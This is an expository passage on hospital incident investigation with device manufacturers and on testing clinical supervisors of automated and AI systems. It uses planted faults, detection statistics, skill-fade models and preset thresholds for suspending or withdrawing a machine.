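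A manufacturer's engineers may also defend their design, even when they are acting in good faith. At Tyler, they believed an overdose was impossible and looked for an electrical fault in the hospital. Manufacturers can also put pressure on hospital staff. In CCNR's *Fatal Dose*, a journalist's account of the accidents, Still describes an intimidating telephone call from AECL after he told colleagues about the Marietta incident, though this is only his recollection. A nurse who fears blame may say less with the manufacturer in the room, especially if the patient might sue. Giving the manufacturer early access to the device is also risky, because a test or software update could destroy the only record of the fault.

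DOTmed argues that every investigation should include the manufacturer, which knows the technology best and may have heard of similar incidents. The hospital does need that knowledge, but it can get it without giving up control. A reasonable arrangement would be as follows:

- The hospital keeps the device and makes a witnessed copy of its data before the manufacturer's engineers touch it.
- A clinical engineer or an independent investigator leads the tests, and everyone agrees the plan in writing beforehand.
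- Staff give their accounts to the hospital first, and then demonstrate what they did to the manufacturer's engineers.
- The manufacturer states in writing what similar reports it has received, including those it attributed to users.
- If the two sides disagree about the cause, the report gives both explanations and the evidence for each.

The fourth condition would have mattered most at Tyler. Hager asked about other overexposures, but only in conversation, and the people who answered may not have known what colleagues elsewhere in the company had heard. A written request would have obliged someone at AECL to search its files, which already contained the letter from Yakima and records of the Hamilton accident and the Georgia lawsuit.

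## Testing whether the oversight works

A hospital has to test its supervisors with known faults to find out how many faults go unnoticed, because a joint investigation begins only after somebody notices one.

### Why signatures and low incident counts mislead

A signature shows that someone was responsible for a check, but not that they could have found a fault. Zaragoza had nine licensed operators and supervisors while its accelerator was giving overdoses. A record of overrides is a little more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI systems that write and test software, points out that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. If a machine is wrong 1% of the time and a doctor has approved 500 outputs in a row, the chance that all 500 were right is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

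As with the TruDi reports, a low incident count is hard to interpret because it depends on several factors:

reports = uses × faults per use × share missed × share causing harm × share reported

Suppose a ward uses its pumps 10,000 times a year, a fault develops in one use in 1,000, and one missed fault in five harms a patient. Suppose also that staff report 22% of the harm, in line with the rough estimate from the intensive care nurses in Riyadh. If staff missed every fault, the ward would expect 10,000 × 0.001 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.44 reports a year, and would have no reports in about 64% of years. If they caught half the faults, it would have none in about 80% of years. A year without reports is therefore weak evidence of whether staff catch half the faults or none.

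*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can change the outcome it predicts, which can also make patients' records misleading. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and sepsis never develops, the alert looks like a false alarm. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) concludes that relying on complaints and serious incidents is unlikely to be enough to monitor the newer generative AI systems, and recommends looking for problems before they cause harm.

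### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faults caught | Faults caught in time, divided by all faults in the test | Someone who rejects everything scores 100% |
| Time to takeover | From the first sign of the fault until the patient is confirmed safe | An average hides the slowest people and leaves out those who never noticed |
| Wrongful overrides | Correct outputs rejected, divided by all correct outputs | On real patients, nobody may know which outputs were correct |
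| Time from report to answer | From the clinician's report until the engineer explains the finding to them | Unanswered reports drop out of the average |

The most useful measure of takeovers is the share completed while the patient is still safe. If a patient stays safe for ten minutes and five nurses take 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18 minutes to take over, the average is six minutes, but one takeover in five has failed.

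*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes dividing a similar delay at AI companies into the time until a monitor flags a problem, the time until a person reviews it and the time until someone fixes it. A hospital could likewise record when the fault occurred, when the nurse reported it, when the engineer answered and when anything changed. It should record the change separately because the engineer may answer without anything changing. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) recommends looking for evidence that reviewers' findings have changed the system.

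The hospital can test its engineers too. It could give them a spare pump with a known intermittent fault, such as the key that registers twice, along with a nurse's written account. If the engineers answer "no problem found", the hospital has reason to doubt their other verdicts.

Catching faults and avoiding wrongful overrides pull against each other, so a test needs correct cases as well as faulty ones. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend combining the two rates in a standard index of how well a person tells right from wrong:

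d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of correct cases rejected)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of faults and rejects 20% of correct outputs, while another catches 80% and rejects 5%. The first scores 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and the second 0.84 + 1.64 = 2.48. The second is better at telling faulty outputs from correct ones, though a hospital might still prefer the first where a missed fault could kill. If each reviewer checks 100 faulty and 100 correct outputs, the standard error of each score is roughly 0.25, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

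### Planted faults

A planted fault is an error put into a simulator or work queue on purpose to see whether the supervisor catches it. In an airline simulator check, the examiner makes an engine or an instrument fail and watches what the pilots do. Nobody is in danger, so the fault can be as severe as the examiner likes. But the pilots know they are being tested and may guess which faults to expect.

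Airport X-ray screening avoids this problem by testing people during ordinary work. Software inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. The screener does not know which X-ray images the software has altered. After the screener decides, the system reveals that the threat was false and records whether the screener caught it. The false images also give screeners something to find, since very few real bags contain a bomb.

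The airport method suits a radiology department best. The department could attach wrong AI results to old scans with known diagnoses, add the scans to the queue, and see whether the radiologist corrects the errors. For the self-adjusting insulin pump in York's guidance, the simulator method is safer. A nurse could look after a dummy patient whose sensor reads too high, along with two other simulated patients who need attention. In radiotherapy, staff could prepare a treatment for a phantom, a dummy used for measuring dose, with the wrong wedge setting.

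A hospital should keep to some rules so that the tests do not endanger patients:

- Never alter a machine that is treating someone.
- Keep test cases out of patients' records, and block any prescription or report that results from them.
- Let real urgent cases go ahead of test cases in the queue.
- Have someone who knows about the test watch it, with the authority to stop it.
- Tell staff that tests take place but not when, and have them treat every fault as real until someone tells them otherwise.
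- Give the result to the person straight afterwards, and remove the test case.

The fifth rule guards against a danger the tests themselves create, which is that a nurse might dismiss a real fault as another test.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose supervisors catch all of 30 planted faults. If their true miss rate is p, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)³⁰. As with the surgical robot's eight successes, setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

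p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

So a perfect score on 30 faults still allows a true miss rate of nearly 10%. To rule out a miss rate of p or more, the number of tests without a miss has to be at least

n = ln 0.05 / ln (1 − p)

which is 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. The hospital can allow a miss or two if it runs more tests.

| Miss rate to rule out | Tests needed with no misses | With one miss allowed | With two misses allowed |
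|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Good supervisors are most likely to fail the shortest test. A team that misses only 1% of faults has a 55% chance of getting through 59 tests without a miss. Its chance of passing rises to 76% if it is allowed one miss in 93 tests, and to 87% if it is allowed two in 124. The hospital must choose the number of tests before it starts, because a team that keeps adding tests until it passes will eventually pass by luck.

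These figures apply only to the kind of fault tested. They also describe the group, not each person in it. If one nurse in 30 never notices a fault, the ward's average miss rate is about 3%, and it may well pass a test for 5%. Finding that nurse requires testing everyone, preferably more than once. (Tracking the decline of one person's unaided skill takes far more cases, as the colonoscopy calculation showed.)

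Whether a 5% miss rate is good enough depends on how often the machine fails. On the ward with ten pump faults a year, a 5% miss rate means one missed fault every two years, and a 1% miss rate means one every ten years. If even one every ten years is too many, more testing will not help much, and the money is better spent on an independent safeguard that does not rely on anyone noticing the fault.

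### Objections to planted faults

One objection is that the conditions are artificial. A fault can be harder to notice in a simulator than on the ward because a dummy does not turn pale, or easier because no relatives are asking the nurse questions. If a hospital cancels tests whenever the ward is busy, it will measure its staff only when they have time to look for faults. It should record the cancellations and recreate the busy periods in a simulator.

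Testers also cannot plant a fault that nobody has thought of. This is a particular problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Mitchell and colleagues note that the designers of these agents cannot list every possible sequence of actions and failures. Testers should add any new faults from each incident report to their list.

People who know that tests occur may also look harder than usual. If a radiologist normally sees one wrong AI result in 1,000 and the test raises that to 20, the measured catch rate will probably be too high. The extra care is useful, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planted faults partly because they keep reviewers in the habit of checking. But the catch rate was measured with planted faults, so the hospital cannot assume it will stay the same without them. The hospital can check the figure by having a second radiologist reread a random sample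 of real scans that the first one passed.

At ten minutes a test, 59 tests take staff about ten hours and 299 take about 50. Split among 20 nurses, that is about three or 15 tests each. Three a year seems reasonable for a pump that could kill someone, but 15 seems too many for one kind of fault on one machine. Most wards will have to plant only the few faults that would do the most harm, and settle for ruling out 5% or 10%.

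### What the 2026 papers propose

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm from the AI less likely and less severe. They describe at least three layers of oversight. In real time, a radiologist corrects a single report. At the systemic level, developers or safety officers watch for trends over days or weeks and may have the model retrained. At the compliance level, an officer enforces the rules and contracts. A hospital that tests only the radiologist will not learn whether a pattern of corrections reaches the people who could fix the model.

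Gaube and colleagues' template records who monitors what, how often, and what each person has the authority to do. They filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The exercise did not measure whether harm fell, and they list how to evaluate oversight as an open question.

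Gan and Gan focus on what happens when an automated checker stops working. They simulated organisations that weigh the cost of keeping staff in practice against the cost of errors.

| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

With the best checker, practice was no longer worthwhile, so the staff lost the skill to manage without the checker. The inputs were invented, and the result assumes that human skill adds less when the checker is better, which is not true of every tool. Still, it is a good reason to test supervisors both with and without the machine's help. Gan and Gan also recommend scoring the machine by itself on the same cases. If people gain less from the machine than its score would predict, they may be deferring to it or making the same mistakes.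 A fall in the machine's score on recent cases can reveal that it has begun to fail without obvious signs.

They also show why planning to retrain staff after a failure is not enough. Suppose skill fades by 10% a month and new training first helps four months after the machine fails. Staff who start with exactly the skill they need will have 73% of it by the fourth month (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). To stay above the minimum throughout, they would need to start with about 37% more skill (1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37). Skill here means the square of d′, less what an untrained person would score, so 37% more skill does not mean catching 37% more faults.

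Regulators already use parts of Gan and Gan's method. American reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status, and anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning. They also take a yearly operating test. American airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. These rules ensure some recent practice but do not limit the share of faults that people may miss. Nobody has yet tried the full method, which would include introducing a checker to teams in random order and repeatedly testing the teams without it.

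That is typical of the field. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes most work on overseeing AI as either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or largely conceptual. The measures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* are also proposals. They include the share of planted flaws that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss.

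### The review of 12 deployments

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil Science, November 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of medical AI. The review found none that reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue overseeing the AI after deployment, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. The article does not name the review, its authors or the journal, so readers cannot check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal. The figure should be treated as unconfirmed.

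Even if the count is right, the article's headline overstates the finding. A hospital may have had oversight that the study didn't report. Evans (2026) found limitations in how reporting guidelines for clinical decision software cover the involvement of health professionals, so researchers may not have been prompted to mention it. The sample is also small. If the 12 studies were a random sample of deployments and none had oversight, the true share with oversight could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%, at 95% confidence.

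There are counterexamples. At Duke, nurses were reviewing the sepsis model's alerts months after its launch. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes a British hospital trust that studied disagreements between clinicians and an AI fracture-detection system while introducing it.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, though most of those did not check continuously for drift, a gradual change in the data or the model's performance. This is consistent with the review, because a hospital can track a model's accuracy without involving clinicians. Andersen and colleagues did not count a doctor's decision to accept or reject an output as monitoring the model. Of the 39 sources they found on monitoring methods, only nine indicated that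 anyone had tested or used the methods in a clinic. Together, these findings suggest that monitoring is patchy and that clinicians' part in it is poorly documented, but not that oversight ends at launch.

### What a bad result should trigger

The right response depends on why the supervisor failed. Gaube and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight give a useful order of questions: was there a cue, did the supervisor notice it and interpret it correctly, and did he or she have the authority and means to act? Retraining helps mainly when the supervisor saw the cue but misread it.

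| Bad result | First response | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| A few people misread a cue that their colleagues understand | Retrain them, then test them with a different fault | Assign other supervisors |
| Most people miss the same fault | Ask the manufacturer to redesign the display or alarm, and add a scheduled check meanwhile | Withdraw that function |
| People notice the fault but take over too late | Redesign the warning, or put help closer | Narrow use to patients who can safely wait |
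| Wrongful overrides do more harm than the errors caught | Review only the riskiest outputs, or give reviewers more information | Withdraw the machine, unless it is safe without review |
| Engineers do not answer in time | Stop using the affected function until they do | Replace the machine or its support contract |
| Staff cannot manage without the machine | Schedule unaided practice, and narrow use to times when a skilled colleague is on call | Withdraw the machine gradually, while staff relearn the task |
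| A missed fault could kill, and nothing else would catch it | Suspend use, provided there is a safe alternative | Withdraw the machine unless the manufacturer adds an independent safeguard |

A single miss in the last row is reason to act without waiting for statistics. In the other rows, a single miss may mean little. One miss in 59 tests is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 7.8%, so it does not establish whether the supervisors miss more or less than 5%.

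Hospitals should set the thresholds before the first test, when nobody has a result to defend. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes preset triggers for recalibrating, suspending, revalidating or retiring an AI model. AEGIS, a Swedish framework described in Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, uses preset rules to approve a new version of a model, approve it with conditions, refer it for clinical review or reject it. But there are no agreed thresholds. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, leaves which measures should trigger action to future research. Until there is better evidence, a hospital can derive its thresholds from the number of missed faults a year it is prepared to accept.

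When withdrawing an automated system would be excessive, an organisation can often restrict its use instead. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a committee limits the AI to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the conditions it gets wrong and reports the problem to the supplier. Staff can also call for help more readily when an automated checker fails unexpectedly. In Gan and Gan's simulation, letting the least practised staff wrongly flag 20% of correct cases instead of 5% raised the share of errors they caught from 21.5% to 50.6%. That could be worthwhile for a day or two, but the extra false alarms would soon tire people.

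The hospital has to repeat the test after any redesign, because users' impressions are a poor guide to whether the redesign worked. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried a new display meant to help people check the work of AI agents. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.
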